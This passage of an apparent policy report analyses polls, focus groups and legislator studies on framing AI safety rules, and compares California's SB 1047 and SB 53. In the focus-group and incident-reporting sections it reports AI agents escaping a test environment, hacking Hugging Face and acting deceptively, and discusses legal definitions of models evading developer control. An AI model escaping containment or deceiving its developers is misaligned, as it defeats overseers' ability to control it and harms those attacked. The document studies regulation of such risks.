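Two of the items come close to testing wording alone, because both proposed a formal review before release. One compared AI to "other products that could affect public safety" and asked for support or opposition. The other mentioned drug approval and offered light-touch oversight as the alternative. Support was 65% for the first and 68% for the second, a difference within the poll's 4.2-point margin of error.

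Support for the national-security item was six points lower than for the formal review that AIPI compared to product safety. Republicans supported the two about equally, at 65% and 66%. Among Democrats, 56% supported the national-security item and 64% supported the formal review, and independents responded similarly. The national-security justification gained nothing among Republicans, whom an advocate might expect it to win over, and may have put off others. The policies also differed, and each party group had only about 350 people, so this is a hint that a proper trial should test.

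#### The alternative matters as much as the wording

AIPI also asked people to choose between stronger and weaker policies. They preferred mandatory standards to a temporary ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%, and preferred the same ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%. If the poll had only offered a choice between the ban and no regulation, it would have seemed that most voters want to stop AI development.

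The questions on data centres show this more cleanly because the wording of the ban stayed the same. When the other option was a local data centre with no AI rules, 57% wanted to ban data centres, compared with 38% when the other option came with safety requirements and help for workers. A drafter who cites a poll should therefore quote both options.

The poll's highest figures came from agree-or-disagree statements. In one, 86% supported a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems. In another, 84%, including 82% of Republicans, agreed that losing control of AI is a serious risk and that Congress should ensure it is addressed. These figures are probably too high, because people tend to agree with survey statements and AIPI gave no opposing argument. Even so, naming loss of control did not make the rule unpopular.

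### Support without fear of catastrophe

Focus groups give some idea of why people support these rules. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants in a dial test turn a dial to show how they react to each part of a message as they hear it. The summary mainly concludes that there is a "compelling narrative" for safety guardrails. It names no sponsor, but the client was probably looking for such a narrative.

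Participants supported six proposals:

- The Department of Energy tests AI systems for risks.
- AI developers report incidents of concern.
- Companies keep a "kill switch" for use in a crisis.
- The United States tightens export controls on AI chips.
- States may pass AI safety laws if Congress does nothing.
- Citizens get more say over data centres.

In the July round, people backed these proposals whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks from future AI, so the rules did not need that justification, at least in these groups. Conservatives were more willing to accept the specific proposals than "more regulation" in general, because they distrusted bureaucracy. Some liberals doubted that the government would enforce the rules competently. This suggests that a bill's title and summary should name the duties and leave out the word "regulation".

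#### Company leaders and a real incident

Engagious found it harder to persuade people that catastrophe was plausible. The July script relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run companies that build frontier models. Liberals found them fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

In July, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, according to *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Claims Journal. The full extent of the incident became public before the August round. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a plain account of a model that escaped its test environment, attacked others and behaved deceptively. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. What had seemed like conjecture in July now seemed real,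 and Engagious reports a sizeable persuasive effect.

The comparison is not controlled, because between rounds Engagious also replaced the argument that AI makes people dumber with one that it is dehumanising, and acknowledged in the new script that the danger sounds like science fiction. Focus groups are small, and Engagious gives no figures for the effect. But the explanation is plausible, and it fits the message tests, in which people responded better to dangers they could picture.

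The usual argument for reliability language is that catastrophe sounds speculative. An actual incident addresses the same problem without dropping loss of control from the justification. An advocate could also describe the incident in engineering terms, as a containment failure, cite it in the bill's findings, and keep a duty to prevent models from evading their developers' control. However, opponents can point out that one hacked company is far less serious than mass casualties.

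Engagious also tested an opposing script, which promised large gains in health, food production and the economy. Participants did not believe many of its claims. Some conservative men raised a better objection themselves, that nothing would bind China if the United States restrained itself. Most of these men wanted a binding international agreement. Opponents in a real campaign would probably raise the China objection first.

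### Other polls on AI rules in 2026

Pollsters with different sponsors have also found large majorities for AI rules. *Common Ground 2026* (2026), released in July by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, reports one of the largest surveys, covering 19,564 adults in 11 competitive states and 28 competitive House districts. Across these places, between 75% and 83% favoured a new federal agency to monitor AI, anticipate problems and enforce regulation. A national survey by the same group in February found 80% in favour, including 79% of Republicans. Its partners were another centre at the university and Voice of the People, a nonpartisan organisation that wants the public to have more influence on government.

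Nationally, 78% supported government tests for AI that makes important decisions about people, such as on insurance claims or hiring, and 77% supported an international treaty to regulate large-scale AI. The comparison is rough, but the gap would probably be larger if addressing familiar consumer harms made rules much more popular. The survey was also unlikely to include unpopular rules, because the researchers chose proposals that earlier surveys had found support for in both parties, as Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026) explains.

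*Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (International Business Times, 2026) reports the results of a national poll that Reuters commissioned from Ipsos, published on 7 October. In the poll, 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported stricter regulation. Of all registered voters, 57% thought the Trump administration was not taking AI risks seriously enough, and 54% thought the same of Congress. Jobs caused the most worry, with 84% calling AI a threat to American workers, compared with 74% who said so of competition from foreign workers.

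Worry about jobs does not always lead to support for rules about jobs. In an earlier Reuters poll, Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025), 71% feared that AI would put too many people out of work permanently, but 61% wanted regulation to ensure economic stability and 68% wanted it to ensure public safety.

A poll in Iowa and Ohio shows a similar mismatch on child safety, one of the strongest themes in the American message test. *AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the poll by Inquire, a firm headed by the Republican pollster Rob Schmidt. Inquire surveyed about 500 likely voters in each state between 19 and 22 October, and did not name the funder in its memo. All ten proposals had at least 73% support. Government safety testing before release had 85% support in Iowa and 87% in Ohio. Banning chatbot relationships with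 minors was among the two least popular proposals, at 77% or less, although stronger parental controls had at least 90%. A message about child safety may attract more attention than one about testing, even though a testing rule is more popular than some child-safety rules.

Quinnipiac University surveyed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September. Claims Journal reports that 91% thought guardrails for AI were very or somewhat important, 81% put safety ahead of innovation, and 73% were concerned about existential risk. Brian O'Neill, an associate dean at the university, said people were much more worried about humans using AI to harm others. This is another reason to lead with a weapons incident instead of extinction.

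#### Who writes and enforces the rules

Some of these polls bear on the choice of legal model, because under the grid model an industry body drafts the standards. In *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a poll of 1,690 adults by the survey company Verasight, 43% thought industry-drafted AI rules are designed mainly to benefit the companies, and only 9% thought they are designed mainly to protect the public. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% did not trust the leaders of AI companies.

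A bill modelled on grid regulation would therefore have a popular justification but an unpopular drafting process. Its sponsors could emphasise that a federal regulator approves the standards and can order new ones. The public is more comfortable with strong government powers than state laws suggest, since 80% in Verasight's poll supported federal authority to block a risky system.

A popular testing rule could lose some of its support if the same bill includes broad federal preemption (the overriding of state laws) and opponents publicise that clause. Only 16% of AIPI's respondents would bar states from regulating AI. Half would let states act until Congress does, and another 20% would let them set their own rules indefinitely.

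### A comparison across seven countries

Political scientists Magnus Lundgren, of the University of Gothenburg, and Jonas Tallberg, of Stockholm University, tested preferences for AI rules with a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between pairs of hypothetical proposals whose features vary at random. Researchers measure the effect of each feature by comparing how often people choose proposals with and without it. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, report results from 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. The survey company Dynata collected the answers in December 2025.

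Each proposal aimed at either safety or innovation, relied on either government or technology companies, and was either national or international. People chose the safety proposals in roughly 56% of comparisons and the innovation proposals in 44%, a 12-point advantage. The advantages of government over companies and of international over national rules were about a quarter as large. The split between safety and innovation was much closer than AIPI's 78% to 8% because every option in the experiment was a form of regulation. Even the less popular features scored above the midpoint of a seven-point rating scale.

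The preference for safety was nearly the same whether the proposals concerned the workplace, policing or warfare, even though moving from an everyday setting to a lethal one is a larger change than most reframing. But the experiment did not include frontier models as a setting. American respondents preferred government to company authority and had no clear preference between national and international rules. China was the only one of the seven countries where the preference for safety was too small to be statistically significant.

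### How far support survives counterarguments

The best evidence that support survives opposing arguments comes from a 2025 survey of 1,202 adults, reported in the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Respondents read a briefing and then judged arguments for and against each proposal. Experts from both sides had reviewed the arguments to make sure they were the strongest available. Between 59% and 69% found the arguments against regulation convincing, including the claim that caution would hurt innovation, while between 77% and 84% found the arguments in favour convincing. At the end, 79% supported requiring AI to pass a government test before use, compared with 81% in 2024.

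So people can agree that a rule has drawbacks and still want it. But these tests of support covered systems that make decisions in fields such as health care, banking and hiring, which limits what they show about frontier AI. The benefits of testing these systems are easy to imagine, and a slowdown would not obviously help a rival country.

Support is lower when people must weigh regulation against a specific loss. In the Iowa and Ohio poll, the alternative to safety measures was putting innovation first with fewer rules. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports on a question that offered strict regulation because of AI's risks or minimal regulation to promote innovation. In a March poll of 1,000 registered voters run by Scott Rasmussen, Napolitan News Service (2026) asked whether it was riskier to let companies develop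 AI with limited regulation or to impose strict rules that might let a country like China take the lead.

| Poll | Sponsor | What the rules were up against | For rules | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | AI Policy Institute | No regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Inquire, Iowa, October 2026 | Not named | Innovation first, fewer rules | 67% | 24% |
| Rutgers University, August 2026 | Rutgers University | Minimal regulation to promote innovation | 59% | 25% |
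| Napolitan News Service, March 2026 | Napolitan News Service | Strict rules might let China lead | 43% | 33% |

The samples, dates and questions differ, so the table does not isolate the effect of any one argument. The Napolitan question asked about risk, so a person could call strict rules the bigger risk and still support some regulation. Still, the China argument seems to reduce support for the rules the most. It left 23% unsure, and those people are the most likely to respond to a different justification.

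Republican support also narrows when the alternative is fewer regulations. Stanciuc reports that Republicans still preferred safety measures, by 50% to 39% in Iowa and 56% to 38% in Ohio. But a sponsor would be overconfident to expect the 85% support for safety testing in Iowa to survive a hostile campaign.

Another poll suggests that the China argument has limits. The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC surveyed 2,140 adults in late September. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. However, the poll asked about each goal separately, so respondents did not have to choose between them, and opponents of a bill will try to force that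 choice.

### How high AI ranks among voters' concerns

Few voters put AI first. In May, Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026) asked 1,500 likely voters in competitive congressional districts which issue Congress should make its top priority, and 1% chose AI. The Marquette Law School Poll (2026) asked 1,076 adults in late July which issue mattered most to them. Inflation led with 35%, and the results table did not list AI.

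Both polls ended before the news about Hugging Face had fully spread, and AI's rank may have risen since. Each also allowed only one answer, so someone worried about losing a job to AI might have chosen the economy. In AIPI's June poll, 74% expected AI to become a more important political issue. Even if AI's share were several times larger, most voters would still choose candidates on other grounds.

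More than seven in ten voters in Iowa and Ohio said they would be more likely to back a Senate candidate who supported AI safety measures. This is weak evidence about elections, because saying so commits them to nothing and the question prompted people to consider AI when they might otherwise not have thought about it. A legislator who opposes a popular but low-priority rule may lose very few votes.

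Majority support for a rule does not guarantee its adoption. In June, AIPI's respondents preferred required review of advanced models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. On 29 September, President Trump announced an agreement under which AI companies would adopt voluntary measures, including outside safety assessments, in place of new federal rules.

Lawmakers may also see the issue differently from the public. Lundgren and Tallberg compared highly educated, high-income respondents in managerial or professional jobs with everyone else. This group still preferred safety to innovation, but less strongly, and it favoured government authority over company authority more strongly. Legislators and their staff mostly resemble this group, so a justification that polls well with voters needs to be tested separately on legislators and staff.

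## Testing frames with lawmakers

Researchers have tested far fewer messages on lawmakers than on voters. None of the studies below tested the same frontier safety rule on legislators with both a reliability justification and a catastrophic-risk justification. They do show what gets lawmakers' attention, what divides them by party, and whether they will publicly support a campaign that talks openly about extinction.

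### An email experiment with state legislators

For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023), two political scientists worked with a nonpartisan AI think tank to email about 7,300 state legislative offices across the United States in late 2021. They randomly assigned six versions of the email, each combining one of three kinds of content with one of two frames. The content was a story, expert information with a fact sheet, or, as the control, a basic description of the think tank with a link to its website. The frames presented AI as either a matter of economic and geopolitical competition or a social and ethical matter. The stories included one about growing rivalry between the United States and China and one about Robert Williams, who was wrongfully arrested after a facial recognition error.

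Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if someone clicked on the linked material, or registered for or attended a webinar that December. Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control, and stories raised it by 34%. The ethical frame did as well as the economic one in both parties. Engagement was higher in legislatures with more staff and resources, and in states that had not yet passed any AI laws.

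The percentages are relative. If 5 in 100 offices responded to the control email, a 34% increase would mean about 7 in 100. The tie between the two frames is also approximate. With about 3,650 offices per frame and a 5% response rate, the experiment could reliably detect only gaps of about 1.4 percentage points or more, so one frame could have drawn a fifth more responses than the other without the experiment detecting it.

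Neither frame was about catastrophic risk or reliability, and ChatGPT did not exist yet. The result is still useful to drafters because a message about harm got as much attention as one about growth and competition, even among Republicans, so an advocate does not have to talk about economic benefits to get lawmakers' attention.

### Why a click is not a vote

Clicking a link takes a few seconds and doesn't commit an office to anything. The person who clicks may be an aide, and an opponent of AI regulation may click to find out what the other side is planning. *Which information do politicians pay attention to* describes a similar email experiment on party candidates shortly before an election, and treats clicks only as a measure of attention.

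A message that gets more attention can also reduce support. *When "Tried and True" Advocacy Strategies Backfire* (Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues, 2021) found that stories, which advocates usually recommend, can undermine state legislators' support for childcare policies. An email about AI could likewise get more clicks but make lawmakers less likely to vote for the policy.

The political scientist Adam Zelizer used a stronger design, described in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*. Working for a caucus in a southern state legislature, he prepared briefings on 16 real bills, then met with about 75 legislators and briefed each on four bills chosen at random. He looked at how the information changed their positions, with about 300 legislator-bill pairs that had a briefing and about 900 that did not. A researcher could test frames the same way by briefing some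 legislators on a frontier bill as a reliability measure and others on the same bill as protection against weapons, then recording who sponsors or votes for it.

### Whether public discussion reaches Congress

Advocates might also try to reach lawmakers indirectly, by changing how the public talks about AI. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, collected 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI from 2017 to 2019, and the 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress from the same period. He used keyword lists to identify innovation, ethics and international competition frames. He then checked whether members of Congress tweeted more about AI in weeks when the public did.

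When public tweeting about AI rose by one standard deviation, Congress posted about 1.5 more AI tweets that week, 22% above its average of 6.7. The increase was 20% for tweets about innovation, 13% for ethics (not statistically significant), and about 4% for competition. Congress had very little influence on the public.

Even so, the share of AI tweets by members of Congress that mentioned ethics rose from almost nothing to about half over the three years, while the public's share rose only from 5–6% to 8%. Public tweets therefore do not explain most of the rise in Congress. Academics, campaign groups or other legislators may have had more influence, but Schiff did not test this.

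Schiff's data have several weaknesses. People who used the hashtag #AI in 2017 were probably mostly enthusiasts and professionals. He warns that the results don't prove cause and effect, since the same news story could prompt both groups to tweet. Congress also posted only about two tweets a week on AI ethics, so a real influence from the public could easily have been too small to detect.

In a separate study of early federal AI policy, *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, Schiff found that broad statements about ethics often failed to become specific policy solutions. He suggests that the solutions may have been technically difficult or unacceptable to policymakers, or that agencies lacked room to adopt them.

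### What turns an AI bill partisan

A frame can also lose votes by making a bill look like one party's project. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) studies this using a survey of 129 state legislators in 44 states, conducted in late 2021 and early 2022, and four AI laws that Idaho, Illinois and Colorado passed between 2019 and 2022. Only about 2% of the legislators contacted responded, Republicans were somewhat overrepresented, and nobody from California or Texas took part.

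They identify four things that can turn AI policy partisan:

1. **The definition of the problem.** Legislators from both parties worried about privacy and opaque technology, but racial bias divided them.
2. **The policy tool.** Notice and consent rules attracted both parties, while stronger regulation divided them.
3. **The people involved.** Academic witnesses could help to keep a bill bipartisan. A contest between business groups and civil rights groups tended to split legislators by party.
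4. **The policy area.** A bill on policing or insurance can inherit the existing disputes in that field.

#### Four state laws

Idaho is the most relevant case for advocates of reframing. In 2019 Representative Chaney, a Republican, proposed rules for algorithms that help judges decide whom to release before trial. Supporters first argued that the algorithms could be racially biased. Opponents replied that this problem was speculative and that the existing bail system was already unfair. Chaney then emphasised transparency, and the bill passed unanimously, but legislators had removed its requirement to show that the algorithms were free from bias.

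The new justification helped win votes, but the original requirement disappeared along with the old justification. The reframing was only part of the reason, since legislators also doubted that anyone could prove an algorithm unbiased. The bill also had a powerful supporter, the American Bail Coalition, which helped draft it. The coalition represents companies that insure bail payments, and algorithms that released more people before trial threatened their business.

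In 2019 Illinois required employers to notify job applicants and get their consent before using AI to analyse video interviews. Both parties supported it. Two years later, an amendment required some employers who used AI in hiring to report applicants' race and ethnicity. A small group of Republicans voted against it, even though it had no enforcement provisions.

Two Colorado laws show that a stronger rule can be less partisan than a weaker one. A 2021 law required insurers to test their own systems for discrimination and report the results. Insurance associations and chambers of commerce opposed it or asked for major changes, while civil rights and consumer groups supported it. No academics testified, and the bill passed on a party-line vote. In 2022 the state paused new purchases of facial recognition by police and public schools. Six academics supported that bill, only two witnesses opposed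 it, and some Republicans voted for it, including some who had opposed the insurance bill.

Jacobson and colleagues warn that early agreement on AI may be a "pseudo-consensus". Republicans may accept a notice requirement because it imposes little burden or implicitly approves the technology, while Democrats see the same requirement as a first step. In the survey, 67% of Democrats preferred formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. The two parties did not differ significantly on requiring companies to assess the risks of certain AI products, but only 45% of all respondents supported this.

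All four laws passed, so the cases cannot show how often partisanship kills a bill. They also predate ChatGPT and most of the AI industry's organised lobbying, which Jacobson and colleagues say has since become more coordinated.

#### Which frames would divide the parties

Judged by the four triggers, consumer protection looks like the riskiest of the familiar frames for frontier bills. Colorado's insurance bill was a consumer protection measure, and the parties already disagree about how far government should regulate business. A frontier bill presented this way would probably attract the same supporters and opponents.

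Reliability is more likely to avoid the dispute over the problem. Like Idaho's transparency argument, it describes a technical defect that neither party has a settled position on. It also makes engineers the natural witnesses. Cybersecurity has similar advantages as long as the bill is about outside attackers. If the bill also covered the military's own AI, the parties would probably split, since 65% of Democrats in the survey thought the risks of autonomous weapons outweighed the benefits, compared with 29% of Republicans.

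Framing AI safety around catastrophic risk may also work better with lawmakers than advocates of reframing expect. Jacobson and colleagues found that bipartisan action was more likely when legislators saw AI as creating a new problem than when they saw it as worsening an old, polarised one. A model escaping its developer's control is a new problem, and neither party owned the issue during the study period.

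The policy tool is harder to reframe than the problem. Mandatory tests, audits and a power to stop releases are formal regulation whatever the bill is called. A reliability justification might persuade a Republican legislator that the problem is real, but that legislator could still prefer voluntary standards. Similarly, the senators who opposed the 2012 cybersecurity bill objected to its regulator and rules, not its subject.

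### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

Events seem to have changed officials' views more than any wording in the message tests changed the public's. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of elected officials in counties, cities and townships, with 524 respondents in spring 2022 and 504 a year later, after the release of ChatGPT. The share who thought government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74% overall, from 43% to 68% among Republicans, and from 75% to 84% among Democrats.

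The 25-point rise among Republicans happened without any change in the question. By comparison, adding a few words about dependence on the United States raised British support for AI laws by ten points. Hatz and colleagues cannot rule out causes other than ChatGPT for the rise. Local officials do not vote on state or federal frontier bills, but some will later run for higher office, and city policies sometimes influence state law.

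The two parties agreed more about AI's effects than about policy. Democrats gave more support to regulation that would ensure AI systems are "safe, robust, and fair", although 72% of all officials thought such regulation would be beneficial. That wording is close to a reliability frame, but the survey did not compare it with another justification. Of the officials, 52% felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, so they may have few settled opinions that a frame would need to change.

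### A British campaign that talks about extinction

Since late 2024, the British campaign group ControlAI has briefed UK lawmakers on the risk of extinction from superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people), rather than reframing that risk as a reliability problem. It describes its work as a campaign "on preventing extinction risk from AI" and says more than 100 lawmakers support it.

#### What the parliamentarians signed

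The text they support, ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, is four sentences long:

- Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and heads of AI companies have said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.
- Specialised AI, such as systems for science and medicine, benefits growth, innovation and public services.
- Superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security".
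- The UK can secure AI's benefits and reduce its risks by keeping its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

Signatories therefore endorse a text that reports other people's warning that AI might cause extinction, while the danger they assert themselves is to security. They ask the government to keep a promise it has already made, without saying what the regulation should require. The text does not mention tests, audits, a power to stop releases or a ban.

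This makes the statement easier to sign than a specific bill. A signatory can also emphasise its least alarming part. In LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), one supporter described the statement by quoting only the sentence about binding regulation. The press has sometimes focused on security too. Fortune (2026) described a campaign to have superintelligence recognised as a threat to national and global security.

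But extinction is in the first sentence, and ControlAI discusses it in its briefings. Some lawmakers have repeated the warning in public. In a House of Lords debate on 8 January 2026, one peer cited an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive of a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 8th January 2026*, 2026).

#### How much support it won

*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an Effective Altruism Forum post co-written by the user lgonza, counts 125 signatories by 5 May 2026. Of these, 93 sat in the UK Parliament and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The 93 were split almost equally between the elected House of Commons and the unelected House of Lords, so roughly 46 of the 650 Commons members, or about 7%, had signed.

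About three staff members did most of this work, starting without any parliamentary contacts. Nearly half of the politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting. Members of a community that collaborates with ControlAI wrote the post, and they disclose this conflict of interest. The success rate also covers only politicians who agreed to a meeting, who were probably more interested than the rest. The campaign shows that a message about extinction does not prevent politicians from several parties from publicly supporting regulation. It had no comparison group that heard about reliability or fraud instead, so it does not show that extinction is the most persuasive message.

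The post also compares ControlAI with older campaigns. Before Britain passed its Climate Change Act in 2008, 412 members of Parliament, or 64% of the Commons, had signed a motion supporting the idea. Signing a motion is a small commitment, but the comparison suggests that ControlAI might need much wider support.

#### From signatures to legislation

In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP and ControlAI supporter, proposed amending a cybersecurity bill to let the government order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. The amendment, drafted with ControlAI's input, defined an emergency to include large-scale disruption of critical infrastructure, serious damage to national security and severe harm to human life. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it, but the Commons had not considered it by early May.

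The amendment combines a familiar legal model with a catastrophic trigger. The emergencies it covers include both infrastructure failure and severe harm to human life, so its place in a cybersecurity bill did not narrow the rule. It also required a government report on the causes of such emergencies, including the development of superintelligent AI. An American drafter could use the same method, since a cybersecurity bill's triggers need not be limited to hacking.

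In September Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reported that more than 70 MPs and peers had asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it, and that the government rejected the approach. The MPs and peers called superintelligence a "national and international security threat" in their letter. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, bills that individual members introduce without government backing very rarely become law.

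ControlAI has continued to combine security and extinction arguments in Canada, where its statement begins with national security, then cites warnings of an extinction risk comparable to nuclear war, and asks the country to negotiate an international prohibition. Advocates who choose between the two frames may be needlessly giving up an argument.

### How lawmakers differ from voters

Lawmakers may misjudge public support. Kalla (2018), in *Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites*, found in a field experiment that most state legislators did not care to learn about public opinion, and therefore misperceived it. *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (CSMaP, New York University, 2025) reports that state legislators respond to national politicians as well as local constituents, and most strongly to politically engaged partisans. A reliability message that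 slightly raises support among the general public could therefore have no effect on a legislator who mainly hears from party activists.

Republican lawmakers also seem more sceptical of strong rules than Republican voters are. In the national poll from February 2026, 79% of Republican voters favoured a new federal agency for AI, while only 38% of the Republican state legislators in the 2021–22 survey preferred formal regulation. The questions and dates differ, and opinion moved quickly after ChatGPT, so the real gap may be smaller. But legislators, unlike most voters, hear directly from companies. Republican legislators ranked private companies much higher than Democrats did as groups to listen to on AI, and company lobbyists will judge a bill by its requirements, however its sponsors frame it.

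Lawmakers can also hear a longer argument than voters do. A campaign can brief a legislator in person, answer objections and ask for a public commitment, as ControlAI did. The extinction frame's poor ranking when short messages were tested on voters is therefore weak evidence that it will fail in a private briefing.

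## What happened to the bills in California, New York and Colorado

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed one frontier AI safety bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed another, SB 53, a year later. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both. SB 1047 had a reputation as an attempt to prevent AI disasters, while SB 53 has "transparency" in its title. But SB 53 names catastrophic dangers more openly than SB 1047 did and requires much less of developers, so the two texts don't support the idea that softer language explains why Newsom signed the second bill.

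### SB 1047 and SB 53 compared

The table uses the version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) that reached the governor and the enacted text of its *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

| Clause | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | SB 53, signed 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm covered | Mass casualties from weapons; mass casualties or $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from crimes by a model with limited oversight; comparably grave harms | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from help with weapons, an unsupervised cyberattack or crime, or a model evading control |
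| Who is covered | Developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train, and of some fine-tuned versions | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with the main duties only for those with revenue above $500 million |
| Safety duties | Take reasonable care, and do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Publish a safety framework and comply with it |
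| Shutdown | Be able to stop training and every copy the developer controls | None |
| Audits | Independent audit every year from 2026 | None, but the developer must disclose how far it used outside evaluators |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, with no injury needed | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger, and mostly only after an injury |
| Liability | The attorney general may seek damages, punitive damages and court orders | Civil penalties only |
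| Penalties | Up to 10% of the cost of training compute, or 30% for repeat violations | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents |

SB 53 covers some developers that SB 1047 would have missed, because it has no minimum training cost. But a company with revenue of $500 million or less does not have to write a safety framework. It only has to report critical safety incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and publish basic facts about each model, such as its release date and languages. This gap could matter because a new company can raise billions from investors and train a frontier model long before its revenue passes $500 million. The thresholds in Anthropic's 2026 draft of a federal bill come from SB 53.

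The bills also differ in who can change the thresholds. SB 1047 required a state agency to update the bill's compute thresholds every year by regulation, with the approval of a new Board of Frontier Models. Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology can only recommend that the legislature change the thresholds.

The most important provision lost was the general duty of care. Under SB 1047, a court could have found a developer at fault for a careless safety protocol, even if the developer had followed it exactly. SB 53 instead penalises a developer for breaking its own framework. Because the state sets no standards for the framework, a developer with a vague one has less to comply with.

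SB 1047 would also have required companies that rent out large computing clusters to identify customers buying enough computing power to train a covered model, and to be able to shut down those customers' work. SB 53 has no similar requirements.

#### Incidents and penalties

The incident-reporting rules in SB 1047 and SB 53 would treat the July 2026 hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents differently. Under SB 1047, a reportable incident included a model acting on its own without a user's request, or a critical failure of the developer's controls, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. SB 53 counts a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone. Its one category that requires no injury covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. If the agents did not deceive OpenAI, the company could argue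 that SB 53 did not require it to report the attack, because nobody was injured.

SB 1047 had much higher maximum penalties than SB 53. For a model whose training compute cost $1 billion, SB 1047 allowed up to $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for later ones. SB 53's maximum is $1 million, or 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company with the full set of duties. But SB 1047's compute-based penalties applied only if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, while SB 53 also fines companies for failing to publish a document.

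SB 53 is stronger than SB 1047 in a few places. If an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. SB 53 also adds a requirement that large developers regularly send the state summaries of internal-use risk.

### Did softer framing win?

SB 53's language is at least as strong as SB 1047's. It is built around "catastrophic risk", whereas SB 1047's central term was "critical harm" and its findings and definitions do not use the word "catastrophic". SB 53's findings mention biological attacks and loss of control. The bill also treats a model evading its developer's control as a separate kind of catastrophic risk, which SB 1047's definition of critical harm did not list separately.

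The public presentation did change. SB 1047 was the "Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act", and SB 53 is the "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act". In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the California Governor's Office promised "commonsense guardrails" that would build public trust and encourage innovation.

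But supporters had described SB 1047 in similar terms. ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures* reported that Wiener called it a "commonsense measure" that put large AI companies' existing commitments into law. The article, from an association of security professionals, presented the bill first as a way to protect critical infrastructure from cyberattacks. This familiar justification was therefore already available in 2024, and it did not prevent the veto.

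The new "transparency" label may still have helped SB 53. But it also accurately describes what the law requires, so nobody can separate the label's effect from that of the lighter duties.

#### The votes

Both chambers had already passed the stronger bill, SB 1047, by 48–16 in the Assembly and 30–9 in the Senate. SB 53 passed the Assembly by 59–7 and the Senate by 29–8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*. Although SB 53 imposed much lighter duties, it gained support only in the Assembly.

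The Senate had also approved SB 53 by 37–0 in May 2025. Advocates should not cite that vote as support for the frontier rules, because the Assembly added most of them in July. The May version mainly protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster.

The decisive change was therefore in the governor's position. A message that persuades voters or legislators might not have persuaded him, and his veto message is the best available record of what he wanted.

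#### The reasons for the veto

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) criticised the bill for selecting models by cost and computing power. He argued that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous, so the bill might give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

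Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. But he objected that the bill lacked an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

SB 53 does not meet Newsom's main objection. It still selects models by computing power, adds a second test based on the developer's size, and does not consider where a model is used. Either Newsom changed his mind about thresholds or they mattered less to him than he implied in his veto message.

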